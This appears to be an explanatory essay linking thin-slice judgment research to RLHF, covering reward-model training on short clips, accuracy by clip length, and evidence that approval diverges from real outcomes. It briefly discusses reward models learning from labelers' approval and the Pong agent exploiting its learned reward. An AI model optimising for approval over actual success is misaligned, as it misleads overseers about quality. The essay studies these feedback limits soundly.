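# What research on thin-slice judgments implies for human feedback on short segments

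## Thin-slice judgments and how short clips train a reward model

A thin slice is a short excerpt of a person's behavior, usually under five minutes long. Psychologists ask strangers for their impressions of the person in the excerpt, then check those impressions against independent information about that person. Some AI developers collect similar judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare short pieces of an AI system's behavior, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict which piece they will prefer. Developers then train the system to score well on the reward model's output. Psychologists have spent more than thirty years measuring when brief impressions are accurate and what sways them. If the two kinds of judgment are alike enough, that work should help predict what a reward model learns from the people who label its data.

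### The thin-slice design

Ambady and Rosenthal (1992) named the method in *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences*, a meta-analysis that statistically pools 38 independent results from earlier studies. They included only studies in which judges saw any one person for 300 seconds or less in total, a cutoff they called rather arbitrary. Researchers had used the method before it had this name. Murphy and Hall (2021), in *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses*, cite a 1974 study in which untrained viewers tried to identify depressed people from two-minute silent clips of psychiatric interviews. They also note that the term still has no fixed definition, and that researchers mostly use thin slices because watching and coding whole recordings takes so long.

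In a typical study, judges rate short excerpts, and researchers compare the ratings with a criterion, an outside fact or measure used to check the judgments. For *Half a Minute*, Ambady and Rosenthal (1993) used videotapes of 13 graduate students teaching hour-long university classes. They cut three ten-second clips from each tape, one near the start, one from the middle and one near the end, with only the teacher in view. Nine undergraduates watched the 39 clips without sound and rated the teacher in each from 1 to 9 on 15 qualities, such as warmth, confidence, anxiety and competence. The judges had no training and knew nothing else about the teachers. The criterion was the average end-of-semester evaluation from each teacher's own students.

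To compare the ratings with the criterion, the researchers computed a correlation, written r. With $x_i$ for the judges' average rating of teacher $i$, $y_i$ for that teacher's student evaluation, and bars for averages over all the teachers:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The correlation coefficient, r, lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 when the points fall exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. For the 13 teachers, with the 15 ratings combined into one overall score, r was .76.

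Because the formula subtracts the averages, r measures only whether the judges put people in the right places relative to one another. Rating every teacher two points too high doesn't change r. The correlation also describes the group of judges rather than any individual judge. In the teacher study, the averaged overall score had a reliability of .85, where 1 would mean that a new panel of nine reproduced it perfectly, but a single judge's score had a reliability of only .36. Much of what one person sees in a ten-second clip is peculiar to that person, and averaging removes it.

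Ambady and Rosenthal called such correlations accuracy. Murphy and Hall object that they show predictive validity, which is a looser standard. The nine undergraduates rated the teachers' warmth and confidence and were not asked to guess the student evaluations. Their ratings predicted those evaluations, but that doesn't establish that the teachers were warm or confident. The student evaluations are also opinions. Ambady and Rosenthal defend using them as the criterion on the grounds that they affect pay and promotion and correlate with how much students learn. Still, if a judge and a student both respond to charm, they will agree about a charming teacher regardless of how much the students learned.

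### Training a reward model on one-second clips

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the agent does, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks nobody knows how to write the rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. A person could watch and assign the reward directly, but these agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, which is too much to watch. Christiano and colleagues instead had people judge a tiny sample of the behavior and trained a network to supply the reward for the rest.

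Researchers usually cite that paper as the origin of the practice, which simplifies the history somewhat. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of learning from preferences to two groups working independently in 2011. Christiano and colleagues say that their method of asking for comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, which tested the idea on simulated answers. Christiano's group scaled it up, using modern neural networks, harder tasks, and real people who were not experts.

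Their method runs three processes in parallel. In the first, the agent acts in its environment, which in these experiments was either a physics simulator with virtual robots or an Atari video game. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, here a trained network, and each episode produces a trajectory, the full sequence of what the agent observed and did. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm keeps adjusting the policy to raise the total reward, as calculated by the reward model.

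The second process collects judgments. The software cuts short video clips out of the trajectories, 1.5 seconds long for the robots and about 1.7 seconds for the games, and shows them to a labeler in pairs. The labeler picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the software discards the pair. The software draws about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and keeps those for which predictions vary most across several copies of the reward model, each trained on a different sample of the data. Contractors did most of the labeling for the standard tasks. They took three to five seconds on an average pair, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours in total.

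In the third process, the reward model learns from the stored judgments. It assigns a number $\hat{r}(o_t, a_t)$ to each observation and action, and the sum of these numbers over a segment is the segment's predicted score. To turn two scores into a prediction about the labeler, the authors use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. The predicted probability that the labeler prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^2$ is

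$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Suppose the rewards in the first segment add up to 3 and those in the second to 2. Then $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first segment is 20.1 / 27.5, or 73%. Sums of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, since only the difference matters. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other.

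Training then adjusts the network so that its predictions fit the judgments. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss}(\hat{r}) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \Big( \mu(1)\log \hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2)\log \hat{P}[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big)$$

Here $\mu$ records the labeler's answer as a weight of 1 on the chosen segment and 0 on the other, or one half on each for a tie. In the example, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, if the labeler picks the first segment, and −log 0.27, about 1.31, if the labeler picks the second. Picking the second pushes the network to change its scores nearly three times as strongly. A tie also pulls the two scores together, but less strongly.

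A single judgment doesn't show which moment in the clip earned it. A score of 3 over 25 time steps could mean 0.12 at every step, or 3 at one step and 0 at the rest. The network can learn which moments earn reward only because the same kinds of moment appear in many different pairs. This is easier with short segments, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives as a reason for comparing segments instead of whole trajectories. It also notes that comparing segments is more common. The formula also assumes that people judge a clip by its summed reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) disputes this with evidence that people also weigh where a segment starts and ends.

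Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error only by assuming that a labeler answers at random 10% of the time. This assumption lowers the 73% in the example to about 71% and limits every prediction to at most 95%. It accounts for slips of attention but not for errors that most labelers share, because the model cannot distinguish those from preferences.

The cycle then repeats, with the improved reward model training the policy and the labelers seeing clips of the policy's new behavior. When the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so volleys went on endlessly. With the full cycle, simulated robots trained on 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as they did with the programmed reward. Results on the Atari games were more mixed. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips,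 a task with no programmed reward, from 900 comparisons that the researchers themselves made in less than an hour.

The basic method has changed little in robotics research. Labelers in *CLARIFY* (2025) compared 1.5-second segments. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people who were not authors of the paper each compared 50 pairs of robot-arm clips per task, side by side and with no option to call a tie. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) still fits its reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. Chatbot developers apply the same method to written answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes labelers rating on a scale how strongly they prefer one answer to another, which developers may reduce to a win or loss before training.

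### How far the comparison holds

The parts of the two procedures match up as follows.

| Thin-slice study | Training on short clips |
|---|---|
| Excerpt from a person's behavior | Segment of an agent's trajectory |
| Judge | Labeler |
| Rating on a scale | Choice between two segments |
| Average over several judges | Reward model fitted to many choices |
| Criterion, such as student evaluations | Quality of the whole trajectory |

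The comparison is weakest in the last row. The teacher study tests how well a ten-second clip represents a semester of teaching. The contractors had instructions not to extrapolate in this way: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For the Atari games, they were also told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. So the labeler judges only the segment, and the training algorithm later moves from the part to the whole by adding up predicted rewards over entire trajectories and training the policy to increase the total. If something matters to the whole but doesn't show in any one clip, the reward model won't account for it, even if the labelers make no mistakes.

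Thin-slice research is about people judging other people, and the usual explanations for its findings depend on that. Murphy and Hall mention that reading others quickly has an evolutionary advantage and that personality tends to show consistently across situations. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect people to be good at judging the movement of a simulated leg. The little evidence about people watching machines is mixed. In the *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021), participants saw pairs of videos of human and AI players moving through a game, and on average they correctly rated the humans' movement as more human-like. Viewers in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026) had to judge whether robots in videos were behaving authentically or, for instance, being steered remotely by a person. Without a disclosure on the video, they were right 52.4%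 of the time. Both studies tested whether viewers could tell what was behind the behavior, but a labeler has to judge how good the behavior is.

The form of the answer differs as well. Thin-slice judges mostly give ratings, and labelers mostly choose between two clips. Christiano and colleagues preferred choices because people made them more consistently than they gave absolute scores. This gap is easier to bridge. Some reward-learning researchers do collect ratings of single clips: in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), participants managed about 14 ratings a minute against 8.7 comparisons, and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) trained reward functions on each participant's ratings of more than a hundred clips per task. A correlation also converts into a rate of correct choices. If ratings and criterion both follow a bell curve jointly, then for two people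 drawn at random, the one with the higher rating is also higher on the criterion with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$. The average correlation in the 1992 meta-analysis, .39, comes out at about 63%, where guessing would give 50%. (Ambady and Rosenthal put it at nearly 70%, using a conversion suited to variables with only two values.)

No study seems to have applied the thin-slice design directly to the labels that train reward models. Thin-slice research involving AI has so far usually used the AI as the judge. *FriendBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell how well two people in a video know each other, and *The Art of Audience Engagement* (2025) has language models rate scientific talks from the first few sentences of the transcript.

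Bakshi and Bose came closest to testing validity by comparing human choices with the reward built into simulated tasks. Crowd workers' labels agreed with the true ranking on 73% of pairs for a two-legged runner and 64% for a one-legged hopper. Bakshi and Bose also labeled pairs themselves on two robot-arm tasks, without knowing which clip scored higher, and agreed with the true ranking about 97% of the time, excluding ties. Expertise may not explain the difference, because the tasks and clip lengths also differed. The built-in reward is also a debatable criterion. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), most labelers facing one kind of pair preferred the segment with the lower true score, even with the scores displayed above the clips, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy.

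Even the 97% measures only agreement about the segment itself. A thin-slice study would test whether the choice between two segments predicts which full trajectory was better. That would be easy to test in a simulator, since the computer already has the score of every trajectory the clips came from.

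## How accurate brief judgments are and how much length matters

### The 1992 meta-analysis

Estimates of the accuracy of brief impressions usually start with Ambady and Rosenthal's 1992 meta-analysis, which other researchers had cited more than 2,200 times by January 2021. Ambady and Rosenthal searched reference lists, their own files and two decades of journals. They found nearly 100 studies, kept the 44 that met their criteria, and merged those that had used the same people, which left 38 independent results. They excluded studies that checked impressions only against people's descriptions of themselves, because such descriptions depend on how well people know themselves. The studies they kept checked impressions against either a fact, such as whether a speaker was lying, or a judgment with practical consequences, such as a supervisor's rating of a therapist.

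All 38 correlations were positive, ranging from .10 to .87. The mean was .39, with a 95% confidence interval of .34 to .48. Some very high correlations pulled the mean above the median of .30. These correlations are for ratings averaged across a panel, typically of a few dozen judges, so a single judge would usually be less accurate.

A panel orders a random pair correctly 63% of the time at the mean correlation and 60% at the median, according to the arcsine formula. The formula assumes that ratings and criterion scores follow a joint bell curve. The gap between the ratings two people receive then also has correlation r with the gap between their criterion scores, and the panel is right when both gaps have the same sign. A panel would need a correlation of .71 to get three pairs out of four right. A panel at the typical thin-slice correlation is therefore clearly better than guessing, but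 it still gets more than a third of pairs wrong.

The effect doesn't seem to depend on one circle of researchers. Of the 38 results, the 11 Rosenthal coauthored averaged .38, the 10 from his former students averaged .40, and the 17 from other laboratories averaged .39. Unpublished failures are harder to rule out. Ambady and Rosenthal calculated that it would take 7,110 unpublished studies with null results to make the combined result statistically insignificant. A true average of zero is therefore very unlikely, but including far fewer missing studies could have made the average noticeably lower than .39.

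The average varied somewhat with what the judges' impressions had to predict, but the differences were not statistically significant. It was .41 for clinical outcomes, such as whether a patient was depressed, .47 for outcomes in social psychology, such as how effective a teacher was, and .31 for detecting deception. In terms of pairs, that is 63%, 66% and 60%. Studies related to education raised the social psychology average. The six of them averaged .56, and the other five studies averaged .35.

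### Comparing lengths across studies

Ambady and Rosenthal considered their finding about length one of their most important. They sorted the results by the total time judges had watched each person, so three ten-second clips counted as 30 seconds.

| Viewing time per person | Results | Mean r | Random pairs in correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 seconds | 7 | .33 | 61% |
| 30–60 seconds | 7 | .44 | 65% |
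| 1–2 minutes | 16 | .39 | 63% |
| 2–3 minutes | 1 | .24 | 58% |
| 3–4 minutes | 3 | .39 | 63% |
| 4–5 minutes | 4 | .45 | 65% |

A test for a linear trend in accuracy by length gave Z = .03, when significance requires about 2. A test comparing the shortest band with all the others also found no significant difference. Ambady and Rosenthal concluded that judgments from less than half a minute may be as accurate as judgments from five minutes.

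This evidence is weaker than it looks because the table compares different studies, which differed in much more than length. All four results between two and four minutes came from deception research, where correlations were lowest on average. Four of the seven results under 30 seconds came from social psychology, where correlations were highest on average. This mix would tend to hide any benefit of longer viewing. Separating the fields doesn't solve the problem because it leaves only one to seven results for each combination of field and length.

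Another result in the same paper shows how comparisons between studies can mislead. Across all the studies, ratings based on a person's face and body had an average correlation of .54 with the criterion, compared with .28 for ratings based on face, body and speech. But in the three studies that tested both conditions, the ratings with speech did better, .42 against .24. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the direction reversed when the comparison was made within studies, and the same could be true of length.

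The comparison with much longer assessments has the same flaw. Ambady and Rosenthal compared their average with those of older projects that had used interviews, tests or long acquaintance. One of these was the program that assessed officers of the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, in which ratings correlated .26 with later job performance. The median over five such comparisons was .31. Thin slices did well by comparison, but the thin-slice studies measured different outcomes in different people. A later meta-analysis, published by Judith Hall and colleagues in 2008, covered exposures from less than a second to 45 minutes and also found no trend with length, though Murphy and Hall warn that differences between the studies could be obscuring one.

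### Comparing lengths within a study

A fairer test shows judges the same people for different lengths of time. In their study of teachers, Ambady and Rosenthal collected ratings of two-second and five-second clips as well as the ten-second ones. With three clips per teacher, judges saw each teacher for a total of 6, 15 or 30 seconds. Longer clips gave higher correlations, but the differences were not statistically significant. With so few teachers, only a large difference would have been significant. For 13 people, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of .76 runs from about .36 to .92.

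In 2007, Carney, Colvin and Hall published a much larger comparison, *A Thin Slice Perspective on the Accuracy of First Impressions*. They used videos, with sound, of 30 college students, each of whom spent five minutes getting acquainted with a student of the opposite sex. They assigned each of 334 judges to one clip length, either the full five minutes or 5, 20, 45 or 60 seconds taken from the first, third or fifth minute. Each judge watched ten of the students and rated them on eight qualities.

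For positive and negative emotion, the criterion was trained coders' detailed description of the student's behavior in the conversation. For the five personality traits, it was the average of questionnaires that the students, their friends and their parents had filled in, and for intelligence it was a 12-minute test. The researchers calculated a correlation for each judge and then averaged the correlations, so the figures below describe individual judges and can't be compared directly with the panel figures from 1992.

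| Quality judged | 5 s | 20 s | 45 s | 60 s | 300 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | .06 | .28 | .25 | .20 | .26 |
| Negative emotion | .31 | .35 | .31 | .33 | .28 |
| Neuroticism | .14 | .19 | .25 | .22 | .29 |
| Extraversion | .22 | .41 | .46 | .52 | .55 |
| Openness | .10 | .22 | .20 | .16 | .21 |
| Agreeableness | .04 | .09 | .12 | .17 | .21 |
| Conscientiousness | .21 | .26 | .28 | .34 | .39 |
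| Intelligence | .24 | .20 | .22 | .24 | .21 |
| All eight | .17 | .25 | .26 | .28 | .31 |

Accuracy rose with length here, from an average of .17 across all eight qualities at five seconds to .31 at five minutes, or from about 55% to 60% of pairs judged correctly. The gain differed greatly by quality. For extraversion, accuracy rose from 57% of pairs to 69%, and more than half of that gain came with the first 15 extra seconds. For intelligence and negative emotion, judges who saw five seconds did as well as judges who saw five minutes. At five seconds, judgments of agreeableness and positive emotion were no better than chance.

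Carney and colleagues recommend 60 seconds as the best trade-off between accuracy and time, since judgments based on five minutes were not significantly more accurate. But only 24 judges watched the full five minutes, compared with more than 70 at each other length, so the study could easily have missed a modest further gain. Carney and colleagues also caution that some of the differences in accuracy between qualities may come from the criteria, which were not necessarily equally good.

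Other comparisons within single studies mostly fit a pattern in which accuracy rises quickly with length at first and then levels off. Carney and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which the correlation for judgments of sexual orientation rose from .35 with one-second clips to .52 with ten-second clips. For longer videos, they cite Melinda Blackman and David Funder, who found that agreement with people's own descriptions of their personality rose only from .22 after five to ten minutes to .26 after 25 to 30 minutes. Murphy and Hall cite a study in which people who had spent three hours with someone judged that person's personality no more accurately than people who had spent 50 minutes.

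Longer excerpts do not always lead to more accurate judgments. In a study of criminal offenders that Murphy and Hall describe, judges rated psychopathy from 5, 10 or 20 seconds of video, and on one measure they were most accurate with the shortest clips. Murphy and Hall know of only one study that varied the length of written material. Readers judged students' personalities from parts of a two-page personal narrative, and their judgments of extraversion, agreeableness and openness became more accurate, though not consistently, as they read more. For neuroticism, readers who had the whole narrative were less accurate than readers who had any shorter portion from the beginning, because the last fifth contained no information about that trait.

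The 1.5-second clips in reward learning are at the short end of these ranges. If accuracy changes with clip length for judgments of robots as it does for judgments of people, a few more seconds could improve judgments considerably, while several more minutes would add little. This is a guess, because it applies findings about judging people to judging robots, and the size of the gain would depend on what the labeler had to notice.

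### Whether one slice stands for the rest

A slice can also be a good or bad sample of the behavior itself, regardless of what a judge can infer from it. Murphy and Hall call this representativeness. Researchers measure it by correlating the amount of a behavior in one slice with the amount in another slice or in the whole recording. The correlation is high if the people who smile more than others in the second minute also do so in the fourth, even if everyone smiles less as time goes on.

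Murphy, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Reliability and validity of nonverbal thin slices in social interactions*, measured six behaviors in four sets of recordings: get-acquainted conversations, mock job interviews, real job interviews, and medical students' consultations with actors playing patients. They divided the recordings into slices of 30 seconds or one minute. The most consistent behavior was gaze, the time a person spent looking at the other. Gaze in two slices from the same person correlated at about .60, and gaze in a single slice mostly correlated above .65 with gaze in the rest of the recording. Nods were less consistent, at about .40 between slices, but the results for nods were similar in all four settings.

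Speaking time had the lowest correlation between slices, at about .25. Murphy and colleagues suggest that how long someone talks also depends on the other person. Someone may be quiet for a minute only because their partner is telling a long story. Gaze, nods and smiles may be closer to personal habits.

When single slices are unreliable, researchers can add several together. The Spearman-Brown formula, from 1910, estimates how many they need. If single slices correlate with one another at $\bar{r}$ on average, the reliability of a total over $n$ slices is

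$$R = \frac{n\bar{r}}{1+(n-1)\bar{r}}$$

Reliability here is the expected correlation between this total and the total from another $n$ slices of the same kind. For gaze, three slices give a reliability of 3 × .60 / (1 + 2 × .60), or .82. Reaching .80 takes six slices for nods and twelve for speaking time. The get-acquainted conversations contained only ten slices, and the researchers analyzed just six from each real job interview, so by this formula even coding every slice they had would not have measured a person's speaking time that reliably.

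The formula assumes that all slices are equally good samples of the same thing, but in real recordings they may not be. Murphy and Hall mention an earlier study of 15-minute conversations in which the amount of nodding in a single minute represented the whole conversation better than the total over several minutes did.

Researchers often want a slice to represent the full behavior so that they can use it to predict something else. Murphy, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Validity of Thin-Slice Nonverbal Behavior from Social Interactions*, tested how much predictive power is lost when researchers code only part of a five-minute video. They related six behaviors to 33 varied outcomes across five studies. Coding only one minute lost some predictive power. Coding the first two minutes, which takes 60% less work than coding all five, lost relatively little for five of the six behaviors.

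Short segments can misrepresent how two people respond to each other. In *Thin Slice Sampling of Video Footage for Mother/Child Interaction*, James, Wadnerkar and colleagues (2012) coded 18 minutes from each of seven sessions of mothers playing with their deaf children, frame by frame. They calculated how strongly certain behaviors of the mother went together with certain behaviors of the child within a short time window, then repeated the calculation on shorter segments. Segments of three and six minutes gave a different pattern from the whole session. With three-minute segments, they wrote, "our conclusions would have differed considerably."

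Two features of that study made it especially demanding. First, a pairing of two people's behaviors is rarer than either behavior alone, so a short segment contains few examples. Second, James and colleagues wanted to describe individual mother-child pairs, whereas most thin-slice research ranks many people and reports one correlation for the group. A correlation of .70 can be excellent for a group and still give a badly wrong picture of one member. A developer studying a single trained policy faces much the same problem as someone studying a single mother and child.

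*A Quantitative Evaluation of Thin Slice Sampling for Parent–Infant Interactions* (2023) covers more families and more kinds of measure, comparing slices of one to four minutes with full five-minute sessions for 56 parent-infant pairs. The researchers counted behaviors and also estimated how likely a parent was to switch from one to another, such as from looking at the infant to looking at a distraction. In many cases a shorter slice was good enough, but this varied by behavior.

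All of this work also depends on how coders record behavior. They can count smiles, time them, or, with much less work, watch the slice and rate how much the person smiled overall. Murphy, Ruben and colleagues (2025), in *How Long?*, checked whether such methods agree, using slices of two or three minutes from five sets of recordings. Average correlations between methods ranged from .58 for counts and ratings of nods to .82 for timings and ratings of gaze. The lowest single correlation, .30, was for nods by people who wore masks while presenting to a virtual audience. The study didn't vary slice length or test broader qualities such as friendliness, but it supports the assumption behind quick ratings that an overall impression can track how much of a simple, visible behavior occurred.

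### Where in the recording to cut

Slices from the beginning of an interaction tend to be judged least accurately. In the 2007 study, judgments based on the first minute were less accurate than those based on the third for most of the eight qualities, though not always significantly. The correlation for intelligence was .11 in the first minute and .30 in the third, and for extraversion it was .29 and .51. Carney and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that strangers start out awkward and act more like themselves once they relax.

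A clip's position mattered most when the clip was short. For extraversion, five-second clips gave a correlation of .02 when taken from the first minute and .42 when taken from the third. With 60-second clips, the first, third and fifth minutes gave .50, .55 and .51. Longer clips may help partly because their starting point matters less. Each five-second figure comes from fewer than 30 judges, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable.

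Measurements of behavior support the same conclusion. In three of the four settings that Murphy and colleagues (2015) studied, the first slice was the least representative, and they advise researchers to avoid both the first minute and the last. *Reliable and Valid Coding of Thin Slices of Video Footage* (Hirschmann, Kastner-Koller and colleagues, 2017) provides similar evidence for longer recordings. It compares ten-minute slices of mother-child sessions with the remaining 40 minutes, roughly. Slices from the middle gave the same results as the rest of the session, but coders didn't agree well enough about slices from the end.

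The beginning of an interaction can be informative even when it is unrepresentative. Murphy and Hall cite studies of medical visits and technical support calls in which the first minute or two helped predict important outcomes for patients and customers. A support agent's opening may be untypical of the rest of the call but still affect how satisfied the customer is at the end. The best place to take a segment from therefore depends on whether the aim is to describe the whole interaction or to predict its result.

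### When a short excerpt is enough

Brief judgments can be accurate only if the quality is visible in the excerpt. Ambady and Rosenthal proposed in 1992 that brief observation works best for observable qualities with an emotional or interpersonal side, such as warmth or dominance, and expected intelligence to be harder to judge. The 2007 results only partly support this. Extraversion was easiest, as they would have predicted, but judges did better on intelligence than on agreeableness, which is a highly interpersonal trait. So it is risky to guess from a quality's name whether an excerpt will show it.

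How visible a trait is also depends on the situation. Murphy and Hall describe a study of preschoolers in which judges rated personality more reliably from some tasks than from others, perhaps because certain tasks gave the children little room to differ. A robot's limp would show in almost any clip of it walking, but its ability to recover from a stumble would show only in clips where it stumbles.

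The behavior also has to be frequent. In the get-acquainted conversations, people nodded about 14 times in five minutes, so a 30-second slice contained about 1.4 nods on average. At the same rate, about 7% of 1.5-second clips would include the start of a nod. Murphy and colleagues (2015) warn against applying their results to rarer behavior such as crossing the arms.

The main worry with agents is an error that occurs once in a long episode. If it happens once in five minutes, a random 1.5-second clip has a 0.5% chance of catching it. Collecting many clips helps, since 700 comparisons involve 1,400 clips, about seven of which would show the error. Seven examples may be too few for a reward model to learn from.

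For a slice to be representative, the behavior has to be stable as well as frequent, meaning that it depends more on the person than on the partner or the moment. People in those conversations spoke for an average of 102 of the 300 seconds, yet a slice of their speech was a poor guide to the rest. When a behavior isn't stable, sampling several situations may help more than watching one for longer. Carney and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which judgments of personality became more accurate as judges saw people in a larger and more varied set of situations, such as telling a joke and solving a logic problem.

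It is hard to count on an agent's behavior staying stable during training, because training is meant to change it. This may be part of why the Pong agent went wrong when Christiano's group collected all their comparisons at the start of training, since the labelers had only seen clips of its early play.

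## Judging competence and predicting outcomes from brief exposure

A brief judgment may predict how well someone does a job, or only how well other people think they do it. The two are easy to confuse because researchers often use people's opinions to measure performance. The difference matters for reward models because they are trained on labelers' approval, even though developers usually want them to reward success.

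### The teacher study as evidence about competence

The best-known evidence that people can spot competence in seconds is the 1993 teacher study. Judges' ratings of 30 seconds of silent video correlated .76 with evaluations from the teachers' students. At that correlation, the judges and students would rank a random pair of teachers in the same order about 77% of the time.

With only 13 teachers, the figure is very imprecise. Statisticians usually put an interval around a correlation with Fisher's transformation,

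$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which turns r into a quantity with a roughly normal distribution and a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. For r = .76 and n = 13, z is 0.996 and the standard error is 0.316. The 95% interval for z therefore runs from 0.376 to 1.616, which converts back to correlations of .36 and .92. In terms of pairs, that is anywhere from 62% to 87% in the right order.

Ambady and Rosenthal repeated the study with 13 teachers at a private high school. The judges' ratings correlated .68 with the principal's, with a confidence interval of about .21 to .90. The principal had given every teacher either a 4 or a 5 out of 5, so the judges were distinguishing teachers the principal thought good from those the principal thought very good. Pooling both groups of teachers and all the clip lengths gave a correlation of .59. The teachers' attractiveness explained little of this.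 When the researchers controlled for ratings of attractiveness, the correlation in the first study fell only from .76 to .74, and the correlation in the second rose from .68 to .73.

Neither criterion measures how much students learned. Ambady and Rosenthal wrote that student achievement, adjusted for ability, might be the best criterion, but that such data are very hard to get, and they recommended it for future research. Harvard Magazine summed up the result as more positive and likable teachers getting higher evaluations, and the data support little more than that. The judges' ratings of how competent the teachers looked correlated .56 with the evaluations, less than the overall score did. The evaluations indicate good teaching only if students give higher ratings to the teachers they learn more from.

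### Student ratings and student learning

Researchers can check whether student ratings track learning by using large introductory courses in which sections have different instructors but the same final exam. They correlate each section's average rating of its instructor with its average exam score. In 1981 Peter Cohen pooled nearly 70 of these studies and found a correlation of .43. He concluded that students do "a pretty good job" of telling teachers apart by how much they have learned from them, and defenders of student ratings cited his result for decades.

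Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, argue that Cohen's figure came largely from small studies. Many covered fewer than ten sections, and in a study that small, only a very large correlation is statistically significant. Because journals prefer to publish significant results, published small studies tend to exaggerate the correlation. Uttl and colleagues found this pattern in the 97 studies they collected. The largest, with 190 sections, had a correlation of .04, and the next largest, with 119, had −.26.

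The average correlation between ratings and learning across all 97 studies was .23, which fell to .12 after correcting for small-study bias. In the 34 studies that controlled for students' prior knowledge or ability, the average was .16 before the correction and −.06 after it, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Uttl and colleagues conclude that ratings and learning are not related.

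That is somewhat stronger than their numbers support. The corrected figure for all the studies, .12, has a confidence interval of .03 to .21, which excludes zero. Removing two outliers raises the uncorrected average for the 34 better-controlled studies to .20, which is also significant. So the case for no relationship depends heavily on the correction, which estimates how many small studies with weak results went unpublished. *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings* interprets the earlier meta-analyses, whose averages ranged from .13 to .43, as showing a small positive relationship. A defender of student ratings could add that teachers have little room to differ when their sections share a syllabus and an exam, which would lower the correlation even if students were good judges.

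Some evidence from schools is more favorable. J-PAL's *Identifying Effective Teachers in the United States* describes research in six school districts where measures based on earlier achievement, classroom observations and student surveys accurately predicted which teachers' students would score higher. But because the measures included earlier achievement, this doesn't show that student opinion alone would have been enough.

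If student ratings are only weakly related to learning, the .76 from the teacher study implies very little about learning. Write $r_{xy}$ for the correlation between clip ratings and student evaluations, and $r_{yz}$ for the correlation between evaluations and learning. The correlation between clip ratings and learning, $r_{xz}$, can then lie anywhere in the range

$$r_{xy}\,r_{yz} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{xy}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}$$

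With correlations of .76 and .23, that range is −.46 to .81. The middle of the range is the product of the two, .17, which is the value to expect if the clips contain no information about learning beyond what the evaluations contain. In that case, the judges would pick the teacher whose students learned more in about 56% of pairs. Using Cohen's .43 in place of .23 would give 61%, and using the corrected .12 would give 53%. All three are well below the 77% for predicting evaluations.

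### Lectures that feel like learning

Unlike correlations, experiments can show what happens when a teacher becomes more polished without becoming more informative, because they can vary the delivery and keep the content the same. In *Appearances can be deceiving* (2013), Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students one of two videos, each about a minute long, of an instructor explaining why calico cats are nearly always female. The instructor stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke fluently in one video, and hunched over notes and spoke haltingly in the other. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember about twice as much as the other students did, but both groups remembered about the same amount.

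The effect on approval persists with longer exposure. After a 22-minute lecture, students rated the fluent instructor higher but did not consistently score better on tests (Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, *Instructor Fluency on Students’ Perceptions of Instructors*). Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues found that fluency made students more confident in their learning but did not improve it (*Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*). Witherby and Carpenter (2022) found that fluency in online lectures biased both students' sense of how much they had learned and their ratings of the instructor.

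In those experiments, approval changed but learning mostly did not. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, found the two moving in opposite directions. They randomly divided students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard into two groups. For one class on static equilibrium, one group had a polished lecture and the other worked on the same problems in small groups before seeing the solutions. For the next class, on fluids, the groups swapped methods. Both groups got the same handouts and slides, and the person who wrote the tests had not seen these materials.

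The 149 students felt they had learned less from the active classes than from the lectures, by 0.56 standard deviations, but scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the tests after the active classes. If both measures follow bell curves, a random student from an active class would outscore a random student from a lecture about 63% of the time, and about 65% of the time the lecture student would feel they had learned more. Students also said they would like all their physics classes taught the way the lecture was, so a system trained on their preferences would have learned to lecture, even though they scored higher after the active classes.

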